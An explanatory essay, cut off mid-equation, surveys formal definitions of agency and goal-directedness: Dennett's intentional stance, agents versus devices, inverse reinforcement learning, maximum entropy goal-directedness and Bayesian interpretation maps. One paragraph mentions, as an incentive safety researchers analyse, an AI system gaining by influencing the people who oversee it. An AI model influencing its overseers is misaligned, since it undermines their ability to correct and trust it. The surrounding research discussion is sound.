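# Defining agency, intelligence and the boundary of an agent in scientific terms

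## Why agents are hard to define without circularity

An agent is a system that steers outcomes toward a goal. Agency is the property that makes it one, and it may come in degrees. People and animals are the standard examples, but economists also treat firms as agents, biologists disagree about whether bacteria qualify, and computer scientists use the word for programs that play chess or book flights. Most people in these fields rely on an intuitive sense of the word. A smaller group of researchers has tried to define scientifically what an agent is, where the boundary between it and the rest of the world lies, and how intelligent it is. They borrow from statistics, causal inference, information theory and physics, and their proposals often give different answers about the same simple system.

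### The circle

In everyday use, an agent is something that acts for goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* starts from a similar definition, that an agent is a being with the capacity to act. But someone who slips on ice moves without acting, so these definitions depend on what separates an action from a mere movement. A natural way to separate them is to say that an action is what an agent does in pursuit of a goal, and that a goal is what an agent pursues. This is circular, because "agent", "action" and "goal" are then defined in terms of one another. The standard philosophical theory explains action as caused by the agent's mental states, but then we can't determine whether a bacterium acts without first finding out whether it has mental states.

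A circular definition of agency does little harm when people already agree on which things are agents, but it can't settle a disputed case like the thermostat. Under such a definition, a thermostat acts when it switches on the heater if it is an agent, and it is an agent if it has a goal. People disagree about whether the goal belongs to the thermostat or to the engineer who built it, and the definition doesn't specify anything to measure that would decide the question.

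Technical definitions often have the same fault. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) collects several from artificial intelligence and robotics. Russell and Norvig's well-known textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors. The roboticist Randall Beer required an agent to be an embodied system that pursues goals "by its own actions". Barandiaran and colleagues objected that these definitions leave "action", "perception" and "goal" undefined, which raises the original question again in different terms. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on assessing agency in AI systems, is a recent example. It describes agency as the capacity for intentional action, meaning the ability of "an actor" to initiate and direct events.

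A non-circular definition has to start from variables, probabilities, causes or physical states, which can be specified for a rock as easily as for a person. From these it must produce either a yes-or-no answer or a number. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2017) asks what makes a region of space with a human in it contain an agent, given that the same laws of physics hold in a region without one. Biehl works in small artificial universes, where every law is explicit, because an account of agents in the real world might only seem compatible with physics.

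Asking whether something is an agent involves three questions: which part of the world is the unit, whether that unit pursues anything, and how well it does so. Answering one need not settle the others. A chess program that loses every game may still pursue checkmate, while a rock that happens to plug a pipe stops the water perfectly but pursues nothing. People can also agree on every move in a chess game and still disagree about whether the player is the program, the program with its computer, or the whole arrangement that trained it. Few proposed definitions of agency answer all three questions. The survey lecture *First-principles definitions of agents* (Baltieri, 2023) notes that several assume the agent, or the variables that describe it, at the outset.

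### What the conditions of agency name

Barandiaran and colleagues began with a description of agency they hoped nobody would dispute, in which a system does something by itself, according to goals or norms, within an environment. They drew three conditions from it.

The first condition, individuality, requires the system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. If an observer had to draw the boundary, that observer would also be an agent and would need another observer to draw its boundary, and so on without end. Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be a source of activity, not just something moved by outside forces. Normativity requires the system to have its own norm, by which its activity can succeed or fail. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) splits normativity in two, which gives four conditions: a boundary, a source of action, goals or norms,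 and adaptation, meaning that the system steers its experience in light of those goals.

Barandiaran and colleagues applied their three conditions to five cases.

| System | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
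| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These verdicts are sensible, but they come from informed judgement, and the authors' own attempt to make the source of action precise shows how hard it is to replace judgement with measurement. They considered energy first: perhaps the source is whichever side pays for the movement. A gliding bird is a counterexample, since the wind does nearly all the work and the bird still steers. They then considered statistical influence, which asks whose changes better predict the other's. Here the trouble is a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it. Except for a split second at the edge, the two descents are almost the same physical process. So they settled on a weaker notion, modulation, which they wrote as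 follows, with $S$ for the state of the system and $E$ for the state of the environment:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q.$$

The first two equations treat the system and its environment alike. $Q$ stands for the conditions that govern how they affect each other. The third equation holds only during some interval $T$, when the system changes one of those conditions, $p$, through its own state. The diver does this by using leg muscles to go from contact with the ground to free fall. The relation is asymmetric because the environment typically doesn't change the conditions in this way. But the equations have separate symbols for system and environment, so someone must have separated the two before writing them.

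Barandiaran and colleagues' final definition tries to supply that division. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and each would run down if cut off from the rest. The network must also alter the constraints on its exchange with the environment in ways that help to maintain some of its own processes. Barandiaran and colleagues say that this is not circular, and they are right that it no longer uses the terms "action" and "goal". But it now relies on "dependence", "enabling" and "maintenance", which they deliberately left general. Dependence may mean dynamical stability in one case and a supply of energy or material in another. That works well enough for a cell, but for a company or a piece of software, two investigators could reasonably choose different meanings and reach opposite verdicts, and the definition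 gives no way to decide between them. The conditions are best read as a list of what a measurement would have to capture. Abel and colleagues doubt that any measurement could capture them without prior choices by an observer.

### Tools for a measurement

A causal graph represents variables as points and draws an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Each variable has a rule that gives its probabilities for any values of its direct causes. An intervention sets a variable or replaces its rule from outside, leaving the other rules unchanged. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates this with smoke and fire. Suppose that fire breaks out on 1 per cent of days, and that smoke appears on 90 per cent of days with a fire and 5 per cent of days without one. Someone who sees smoke should raise the probability of fire from 1 to about 15 per cent, but someone who makes smoke with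 a smoke machine should leave it at 1 per cent. In symbols, $P(\text{fire} \mid \text{smoke})$ differs from $P(\text{fire} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{smoke}))$, where "do" marks the intervention.

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable $X$ it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

which comes to one bit for a fair coin. Mutual information, $I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$, is the amount by which knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. Say that a friend reports the coin toss over a bad telephone line and the listener hears the right result nine times in ten. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the report carries about 0.53 bits. A report that is right half the time carries nothing. One that is always wrong carries the full bit, because the listener can simply reverse it.

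Mutual information is symmetric, so the coin carries the same 0.53 bits about the report. The number alone cannot show which one influenced the other. Determining that requires an intervention, such as making the friend say "heads" and seeing whether the coin turns over, or some other causal knowledge.

The vocabulary for choice comes from decision theory. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the world is in a hidden state $z_t$ at step $t$. The acting system receives an observation $x_t$, which depends on that state but reveals only part of it, and takes an action $a_t$. The world then moves to a new state with probability $T(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)$. A policy, $\pi(a\mid h)$, gives the probability of each action for each history $h$ of observations and past actions. A utility function assigns higher numbers to the outcomes the system is said to pursue, and the best policy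 maximizes expected utility.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Going right has an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left has 0.30.

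Adding a smell that points to the correct side 80 per cent of the time makes the problem a simple POMDP. Following the smell scores 0.65, so the mouse does better by always going right. If the smell is 95 per cent reliable, following it scores 0.725 and is the better policy.

If an agent is any system whose behaviour maximises some utility function, then everything is an agent. A function that assigns the same number to every outcome makes every policy optimal, including that of a rock. Abel and colleagues trace this point to early work on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a system's goals from its behaviour.

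### Where reinforcement learning puts the line

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards, defines an agent precisely by assuming the boundary between agent and environment. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), Abel, Bowling and colleagues begin with an interface, which is a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations. An agent is then any function from histories to probabilities over actions, and an environment is any function from histories to probabilities over observations. The researchers remark that the two definitions are mirror images. Swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and vice versa, so which one counts as the agent depends on how somebody labelled the sets.

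*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats "agent" and "policy" as the same thing. By that definition, a rock is an agent if someone lists two actions for it and it always takes one of them. This is harmless in engineering, because whoever builds a robot knows which wires carry the motor commands, but it is less helpful for a system whose parts nobody has labelled. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents demonstration software for general reinforcement learning, acknowledges that the standard model is "implicitly *dualistic*", whereas a real agent is inside its environment.

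AI safety researchers have a practical reason to want more than this. They analyse incentives, such as whether a system would gain by influencing the people who oversee it, using diagrams in which one variable is already labelled "decision" and another "utility". Kenton and colleagues point out that modellers often assume such a diagram with little justification, and that a mistake in it carries over into the safety analysis. Levine adds that the safety of an AI agent depends on its beliefs as well as its goals. For example, a delivery drone with a harmless goal and a faulty map can set a pizza down on a highway. To check the goals or beliefs of an actual system, researchers need to know what would count as a goal or a belief.

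### Five test systems

A few simple systems put pressure on different parts of a definition.

Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and so stops the water very well. If we define agents only by how good their outcomes are, the rock counts as an agent, and nearly everyone would regard that as an error.

The thermostat is a harder case, because informed people disagree about it. It responds to the temperature, and its responses keep the room warm. Levine proposes wiring its output to an air conditioner instead of the heater. Whenever the room gets too cold, the thermostat then turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder still. One can conclude either that the thermostat never had a goal, or that it had one but could not detect that its actions now had a different effect.

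The mouse is the clear example of an agent, so a definition that excludes it is too strict. If the cheese is usually on the left and the mouse has had a chance to learn this, it goes left.

A trained policy that no longer learns is an intermediate case between the mouse and the thermostat. During training, a program adjusts the policy until the policy earns a high reward. Engineers then freeze it for use. The frozen policy may play a game very well, yet keep making the same moves after someone reverses the controls. Its behaviour looks purposeful, but the process that fitted the behaviour to the goal has ended, so it is unclear whether the agent is the policy, the training process or the two together.

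The glider, a pattern in the Game of Life, is a test case for the boundary of an agent. The game is played on a grid of cells that are each on or off. An off cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, an on cell stays on if two or three are, and every other cell is off at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five on cells that reappears in the same shape after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. *Emergence Explained* stresses that the rules contain no glider algorithm and only turn individual cells on and off. The cells stay in place, so the glider is made of different cells as it moves. It can survive some disturbances but not others, and *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (Beer, 2014) maps its reactions to those it survives. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey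 and Gaul) aims to derive the conditions for its survival from its own organisation, without an outside standard of what survival requires.

Few people would call a glider an agent in any rich sense, but it is hard even to define what counts as the same glider over time. Biehl considers two gliders that collide and leave one glider. Methods that pick out patterns one time step at a time can find gliders before and after the collision, but they don't establish whether the later glider is one of the original two or a new one.

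## Agency as the usefulness of explaining a system by its goals

One family of definitions treats a system as an agent to the extent that a goal predicts its behaviour better than a mechanical description does. For example, considering which moves would help a chess program win is a good way to guess its next move, but attributing a goal to a rock in a pipe does not help predict what the rock will do.

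### Dennett's stances

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict a system. In the physical stance, an observer uses the system's material make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, the observer ignores the materials and assumes that the system will do what its designer meant it to do, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act on them.

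The intentional stance can greatly narrow the range of likely actions, even when it can't pick out a single one. A chess position usually allows many legal moves, for example, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. Dennett concluded that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and extensively really has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them. His description of the stance still uses the word "agent", which the formal versions below replace with the optimisation of a function.

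Dennett himself raised the objection that if being explainable by beliefs and desires were enough to make something an agent, everything would be one. For example, the lectern in his lecture room behaves exactly like a rational being that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He replied that attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew it would stay put and chose its desires to fit.

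That reply invites another objection, which Dennett credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians who were good enough at physics could predict every human movement from the particles. Attributing beliefs and desires to humans would not improve their predictions either, so humans would be like lecterns to them. Dennett answered with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict each motion of the broker's fingers, but they miss a real pattern unless they also see that countless other motions would have had the same effect on the market. In his view, observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

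The two replies are in tension, because the lectern fails due to what the audience already knew, while the broker passes regardless of what the Martians already know. Keeping both verdicts requires a measure of the gain from attributing a goal that doesn't depend on the observer, or at least one that states what the observer assumes.

### Devices and agents

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) replaced the human observer with an explicit calculation. They call a system a device when they describe it by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when they describe it by a function that it optimises. Every system can be described both ways. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat's description as a device ("if it is too cold, start heating") is about as simple as its description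 as an agent ("keep the room near the set temperature"). The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can be described as an agent that "wants to win at Go", whereas its description as a device is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

The calculation assumes that somebody has already marked off the system, with inputs $x_t$ and outputs $y_t$ at each step, so it doesn't address where the boundary lies. It starts with a set of devices. Each device $d$ gives a probability to any sequence of outputs, and each has a prior weight $w_d$. Their weighted average is

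$$M_d(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T})=\sum_d w_d\, d(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T}).$$

Modelling the agents takes more work. Orseau and colleagues adapt inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. For each utility function $u$ on a list, they compute the best actions at every step. They then assume that the system takes a best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. Since the system's error rate is unknown, they average over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1.

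Suppose there are four possible moves at each step and exactly one is best. A path of ten best moves then has probability 1/11 under that goal. A particular path with nine best moves and one mistake has probability 1/330. Blind guessing would give either path a probability of about one in a million, so a goal can survive some mistakes. Averaging over the goals gives $M_g$, and Bayes' rule with equal prior odds gives the verdict:

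$$P(\text{agent}\mid x_{1:T},y_{1:T})=\frac{M_g(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T})}{M_d(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T})+M_g(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T})}.$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter chose the triangle's moves, so the tests concern paths and not real mechanisms. The devices could react only to the kind of square in front of the triangle and to its last move, which still allows more than $10^{14}$ rules. The agents had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The table gives the negative log likelihood of each path. A lower value means the path is more probable under that explanation, and a difference of one unit is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

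| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

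The odds in favour of an agent are about 940 to 1 for the straight path. The 66-step path is nearly twice as long as necessary, but it also counts as an agent's because most wrong paths would never have reached the balloon.

The other results depend more on what the observer put on the lists. The path that changed direction scores 30.30 only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals partway, with a probability that shrinks as the path goes on. With fixed goals it scores 92.14, and the device explanation does better. The wall-following path looks like the work of something trying to avoid walls, but that goal was not among the four listed. Orseau and colleagues reply that the rule "turn right at a wall" is so simple that the appearance of agency fades. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare that rule with the goal of avoiding walls. For the random path, the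 calculation gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device. Yet guessing each move with probability 1/4 would score 138.6, better than either explanation. Because the probabilities of device and agent must add up to one, they can't show that both explanations are poor.

Orseau and colleagues consider including every device that a computer program can describe, with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$ for a program $\ell$ bits long. But one such program takes a goal as input and works out the best actions. Any agent can therefore also be described as a device by adding this planning program, and the agent description's advantage can never exceed the fixed penalty for the program's length, however long the observation lasts. They suggest also penalising programs for the time they take to run. The agent description is not penalised for its planning, however, so everything may now look like an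 agent, and they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. That penalty is reasonable, but it is a choice, and whether some systems count as agents will depend on it.

### Some goal fits any behaviour

Any behaviour fits some goal, even if we exclude the constant utility function, under which every policy is optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a system with no preferences may behave in any way, including exactly as if it had some. The Alignment Forum post *A simple toy coherence theorem* shows that an observer who may choose rewards freely at each step can reward whatever the system did. The economist Zambrano (2005) similarly proved that when an analyst knows nothing about someone's payoffs or beliefs, any sequence of actions could be the choice of a utility maximiser.

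An observer therefore has to restrict the functions. The Alignment Forum post allows only functions that assign value to the final state, with no rewards along the way. Some policies are then not optimal for any non-trivial goal. Orseau and colleagues made a similar restriction by limiting the possible goals to the four balloons.

Even under sensible restrictions, several goals usually remain possible. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that if a policy sometimes takes every optimal action and never takes any other, it reveals the reward only up to changes that leave the optimal actions the same. A policy that makes mistakes can reveal more if it makes the mistakes that lose more reward less often, because the frequency of each mistake then indicates how much reward it loses. Some ambiguity still remains. In a numerical example,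 *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) reconstructed a reward from full knowledge of the optimal policy and of how the environment responds. The reconstructed reward led to almost the same policy, but it was not the true reward.

This is less damaging to Dennett's view than it may seem, because he accepted that two sets of beliefs and desires may predict a person's behavior about equally well. A system can be an agent even if nobody can say exactly which of several goals it has, as long as some of them predict its behavior well.

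In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that an observer who doesn't know how rational a system is can't uniquely split its policy into a reward and a way of planning. For example, a mouse that always reaches the cheese might be trying to reach it and planning perfectly, or trying to avoid it and planning as badly as possible. Choosing the simplest split doesn't solve the problem, because false splits can be about as simple as the true one, and acting on them can lead to bad decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions that can't come from observing behaviour.

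Another response is to ask how likely the fit would be by coincidence. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares two ways of generating policies. The first draws a random reward function and finds a near-optimal policy for it. The second uses sparse rewards, which are tied to chosen states or transitions, and is treated as producing more goal-directed policies. A policy's score is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first, so it gets no credit merely because some reward function would explain it.

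### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a numerical measure rather than a choice between two labels. It applies to any variable in a causal graph that someone proposes to treat as a decision. The variable is goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that we can predict its value better than chance by assuming that it optimises that function.

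To apply this, one has to know what the hypothesis predicts. Taken strictly, it predicts perfect play, and a single mistake would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that the system could attain, and at each level they take the most random policy that attains it. The most random policy has the highest entropy, so it assumes a degree of success and nothing more. Any other policy with the same success would build in some further assumption, for instance that the mouse goes wrong only when the cheese is on the left. MEG then uses whichever of these policies best predicts the actual policy $\pi$:

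$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\Pi_U$ is the set of most random policies, $D$ ranges over the decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at each decision, and $|D|$ is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the decision, and the second is the score for a random guess.

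Take a mouse that sees the cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or right, and moves toward it with probability 0.8. Let utility be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The most random policies for this utility go toward the cheese with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ stands for how reliably the mouse pursues cheese. Setting $\beta=\log 2$ gives 0.8, which matches the mouse. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then $0.8\log 0.8+0.2\log 0.2=-0.50$. For a coin toss it would be $\log\frac12=-0.69$. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69 nats, which is exactly one bit. A mouse that moves at random scores zero.

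Doubling every utility doesn't change a system's goals, so it shouldn't change the score. An earlier method from inverse reinforcement learning did give a different score, because it put the utility into a formula like the one above with $\beta$ fixed at 1. For a mouse that always reaches the cheese, the average log probability was −0.13 with the original utility and −0.018 with the doubled one. MEG searches over all values of $\beta$, so doubling the utility only halves the best $\beta$ and leaves the score unchanged.

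MEG is also zero for any utility that the system can't affect. If the mouse can't affect the weather, every policy attains the same expected utility from it. The most random policy at that level therefore predicts the mouse's actions no better than blind guessing, so MEG is zero.

When the utility function is unknown, an observer can choose a target variable and take the highest score over all utility functions of that variable. If the variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively only three such functions: one with higher utility for getting the cheese, one with higher utility for missing it, and one with equal utility for both.

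MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The policy has to get from the top left corner to the top right, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind blows it one square further up than intended. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. The first experiment used policies that moved at random a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time and otherwise chose the best action. As $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and then 0.9, MEG measured against the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20 and then 0.008. The researchers also trained a small neural network to find the utility function that best explained each policy, and MEG measured against those functions fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then 0.09.

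The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 probably comes from how errors are modelled. At a given level of success, the most random policy makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The test policies made mistakes as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, so the true reward predicted their behaviour poorly.

The second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, and measured the optimal policy each time.

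| Goal squares | MEG toward the true reward | MEG toward the best-fitting utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The scores in the middle column mostly fall as the target grows, because more policies reach a large target and so reaching it is weaker evidence of aiming. The right-hand column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares explains its behaviour better than the goal it was optimal for. In principle the best-fitting utility should never score below the true one, but with a single goal square it does. The search for it can get stuck, so it gives only a lower bound.

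### What the score can miss

MEG gives a policy that reliably does the worst thing for a utility the same score as one that reliably does the best. A mouse that always flees the cheese gets 0.69, just like a mouse that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is no accident, and they offer a version with a minus sign for policies that do worse than chance. The sign matters when someone reverses the controls of a frozen policy that used to reach the cheese every time. The policy now misses every time, but its unsigned MEG is still 0.69.

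Measuring how strongly a system pursues goals about its own actions causes a different problem. With a rich enough set of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, since some function rewards exactly the actions it takes. MEG avoids this by letting the observer choose target variables that exclude the actions, such as positions on a grid. The score then depends heavily on that choice, and it may be misleadingly low if the system strongly pursues something that nobody thought to measure. MacDermott and colleagues accept this and treat MEG as measuring the evidence of goal-directedness that a given set of variables provides, so a low score need not mean that the system has no goal.

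The score also depends on which situations the policy encounters. Suppose two policies differ only in their first move, with one turning left and the other right. Either policy would head straight for some target after a left turn and wander after a right turn. Their scores could then be arbitrarily far apart, even though the policies are almost identical.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) draw a sceptical conclusion from problems like these, but some of their counterexamples are weak. They argue that the definition is too permissive because random wandering in a grid without cheese is indistinguishable from the pursuit of cheese. But MEG gives every policy in that grid a score of zero, which means no evidence of goal-directedness. It also gives zero to a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it turns, provided that both outcomes have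 the same utility.

Their objection about how finely to specify goals is stronger. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In one CliffWorld case, the narrower goal fits better than the true one. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if some intermediate variables carry all of a decision's influence on a target, the decision scores at least as high toward those variables as toward the target. This helps an observer find signs of a long-term goal in its short-term effects, but it also means that the score can't distinguish a means from an end.

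Rajcic and Søgaard add that most systems of interest interact with other systems. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's policy, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. They conclude that such measures show only how well a system fits a modelling framework. Dennett could accept most of this and still say that the degree of fit is a fact, since it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion once the variables, utilities and situations are fixed.

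The rock in the pipe is still a problem. Kenton and colleagues use it as an objection to the test of Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system does, and the formulas support the objection. Suppose rocks come in eight sizes, and only a rock of this one's size seals the pipe. If an observer treats the rock's size as a decision, its MEG toward stopping the water is $\log 8$, or 2.08 nats, three times the score of the perfect mouse. If sealing the pipe is the only goal on the list, the method of Orseau and colleagues makes the rock an agent with probability 0.8. Kenton and colleagues also point out that when there are only a few possible behaviours, no description is much shorter than any other, so comparing their lengths gives little evidence either way.

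A defender can reply that the observer rigged the test by listing sealing the pipe as a goal only because the rock happens to do it. If the list has eight goals, one for each size, the probability that the rock is an agent falls to exactly one half, its starting value. This is Dennett's answer about the lectern, and it works for the device comparison. It doesn't work for MEG, which compares the goal with chance and never with a mechanical description. An observer could make the rock's MEG zero by assuming that the rock has only one possible size, but then the result depends on which alternatives the observer imagines.

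*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes the general objection that people who infer agency from behaviour alone will mistake mimicry for agency. Dennett thought that an explanation by goals is less likely to fit by accident as behaviour becomes richer. The control mechanism of a simple thermostat would work just as well on a water tank or a train. A thermostat that could also notice people shivering, buy fuel from the cheapest dealer and check the weather stripping could do hardly any other job, and its states would be about heating in a much fuller sense. Looking for richer behaviour helps with people and animals, but not with a rock, which has no rich behaviour to examine.

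The remaining defence is to watch the system in more situations. If the same rock is put into pipes of eight different widths, each equally likely, it seals one in eight, which is no better than picking a size at random, so its MEG drops from 2.08 to zero. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring MEG under such interventions but leave it to future work, while Kenton and colleagues base their definition on whether the system adapts to such changes. Someone still has to choose the range of pipes for a score based on prediction, and a fixed rule that a designer had fitted to the whole range would score as well as a system that worked out each case for itself.

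## Agency as a consistent reading of a system's states as beliefs and goals

Another line of work keeps Dennett's idea that treating something as an agent is a matter of interpretation, but replaces predictive success with a test of consistency. An observer assigns beliefs and goals to a system's internal states, then checks whether the states change as those beliefs ought to change. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) developed the test for beliefs alone, and *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) added goals and actions. This approach, called as-if agency, treats a system as an agent relative to an interpretation that is consistent with its dynamics, and leaves open whether the system is also a "true" agent.

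### From internal states to beliefs

The construction starts with a machine that has a set of internal states, a set of inputs, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state $m'$ for each current state $m$ and input $x$. The observer has to know this rule, which Biehl and Virgo admit is a strong assumption.

The observer then adds an imagined world and an interpretation map. The imagined world has hidden states $z$ and a rule, $\kappa(z',x\mid z)$, which gives the probability that the world moves from $z$ to $z'$ and sends the machine the input $x$. The interpretation map, $\psi(z\mid m)$, turns each internal state $m$ of the machine into a probability distribution over the hidden states, which is the belief the observer assigns to the machine in that state.

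Suppose that the machine is in state $m$, receives input $x$ and moves to $m'$. Bayes' rule determines what someone with the old belief should now believe, and the map must assign exactly that belief to the new state:

$$\psi(z'\mid m')=\frac{\sum_z \kappa(z',x\mid z)\,\psi(z\mid m)}{\sum_{z''}\sum_z \kappa(z'',x\mid z)\,\psi(z\mid m)}.$$

The numerator is the probability, under the old belief, that the world moved to $z'$ and sent $x$. The denominator is the total probability of $x$. The equation must hold for every transition the machine can make, unless the denominator is zero. A zero denominator means the input was impossible under the old belief, so Bayes' rule is undefined and any new belief is allowed.

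Take a mechanical mouse with two internal states, Left and Right. At each step it detects a smell of cheese from one side and goes into the state of that name, whatever state it was in before. Let the observer imagine that someone puts the cheese in a new place at every step, on either side with equal probability, and that the smell comes from the correct side 80 per cent of the time. One map that passes the test assigns the Left state a probability of 0.8 that the cheese is on the left, and the Right state a probability of 0.2. After a smell from the left, Bayes' rule gives

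$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.2}=0.8,$$

and the mouse is now in the Left state, to which the map assigns 0.8. After a smell from the right, the rule gives 0.2, which also matches. A map that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 fails, because Bayes' rule still gives 0.8 and 0.2.

Whether the reading is consistent depends on the imagined world as well as the map. If the cheese stays in one place, a second smell from the left should raise the probability that it is on the left from 0.8 to about 0.94. But the mouse is in the same state after one smell as after two, so that state would have to represent both probabilities. In such a world, no map that gives the two states different beliefs is consistent.

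Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that accumulates evidence. It receives a stream of heads and tails and stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. An observer can read it as working out which of two coins produces the stream, one that lands heads 75 per cent of the time or one that lands heads 25 per cent. When the stored number is $k$, the odds in favour of the first coin are $3^k$ to 1, so a surplus of two heads gives odds of 9 to 1, and another head raises them to 27 to 1.

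An observer can read a machine that stores the numbers of heads and tails separately in the same way, since the two totals determine the difference. The observer can also read it as estimating the bias of a single coin, where the bias could have any value. After six heads and two tails, the first reading gives odds of 81 to 1 between the two coins, while the second gives an expected chance of heads of 0.7. Both readings pass the test, and nothing in how the machine works favours one over the other.

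The test is fragile because, as Virgo and colleagues show, for a finite machine it depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. If any state can follow any other on any input, all the states must carry the same belief. If the mouse goes into the wrong state even once in a million steps, a smell from the left can lead to either state, so both must carry the belief 0.8. A smell from the right requires both to carry 0.2, and no map can satisfy both requirements. Such a rare error would hardly change a score based on prediction. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate inference, which might tolerate such errors, but they don't supply any.

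### Adding goals

A machine that only updates beliefs pursues nothing. Biehl and Virgo therefore give each internal state $m$ a fixed output $\omega(m)$, and they turn the imagined world into a POMDP in which the outputs are actions. The world's rule becomes $\kappa(z',x\mid z,a)$, and a reward function $r(z,a)$ represents the goal. For any belief $b$, the highest expected total reward is

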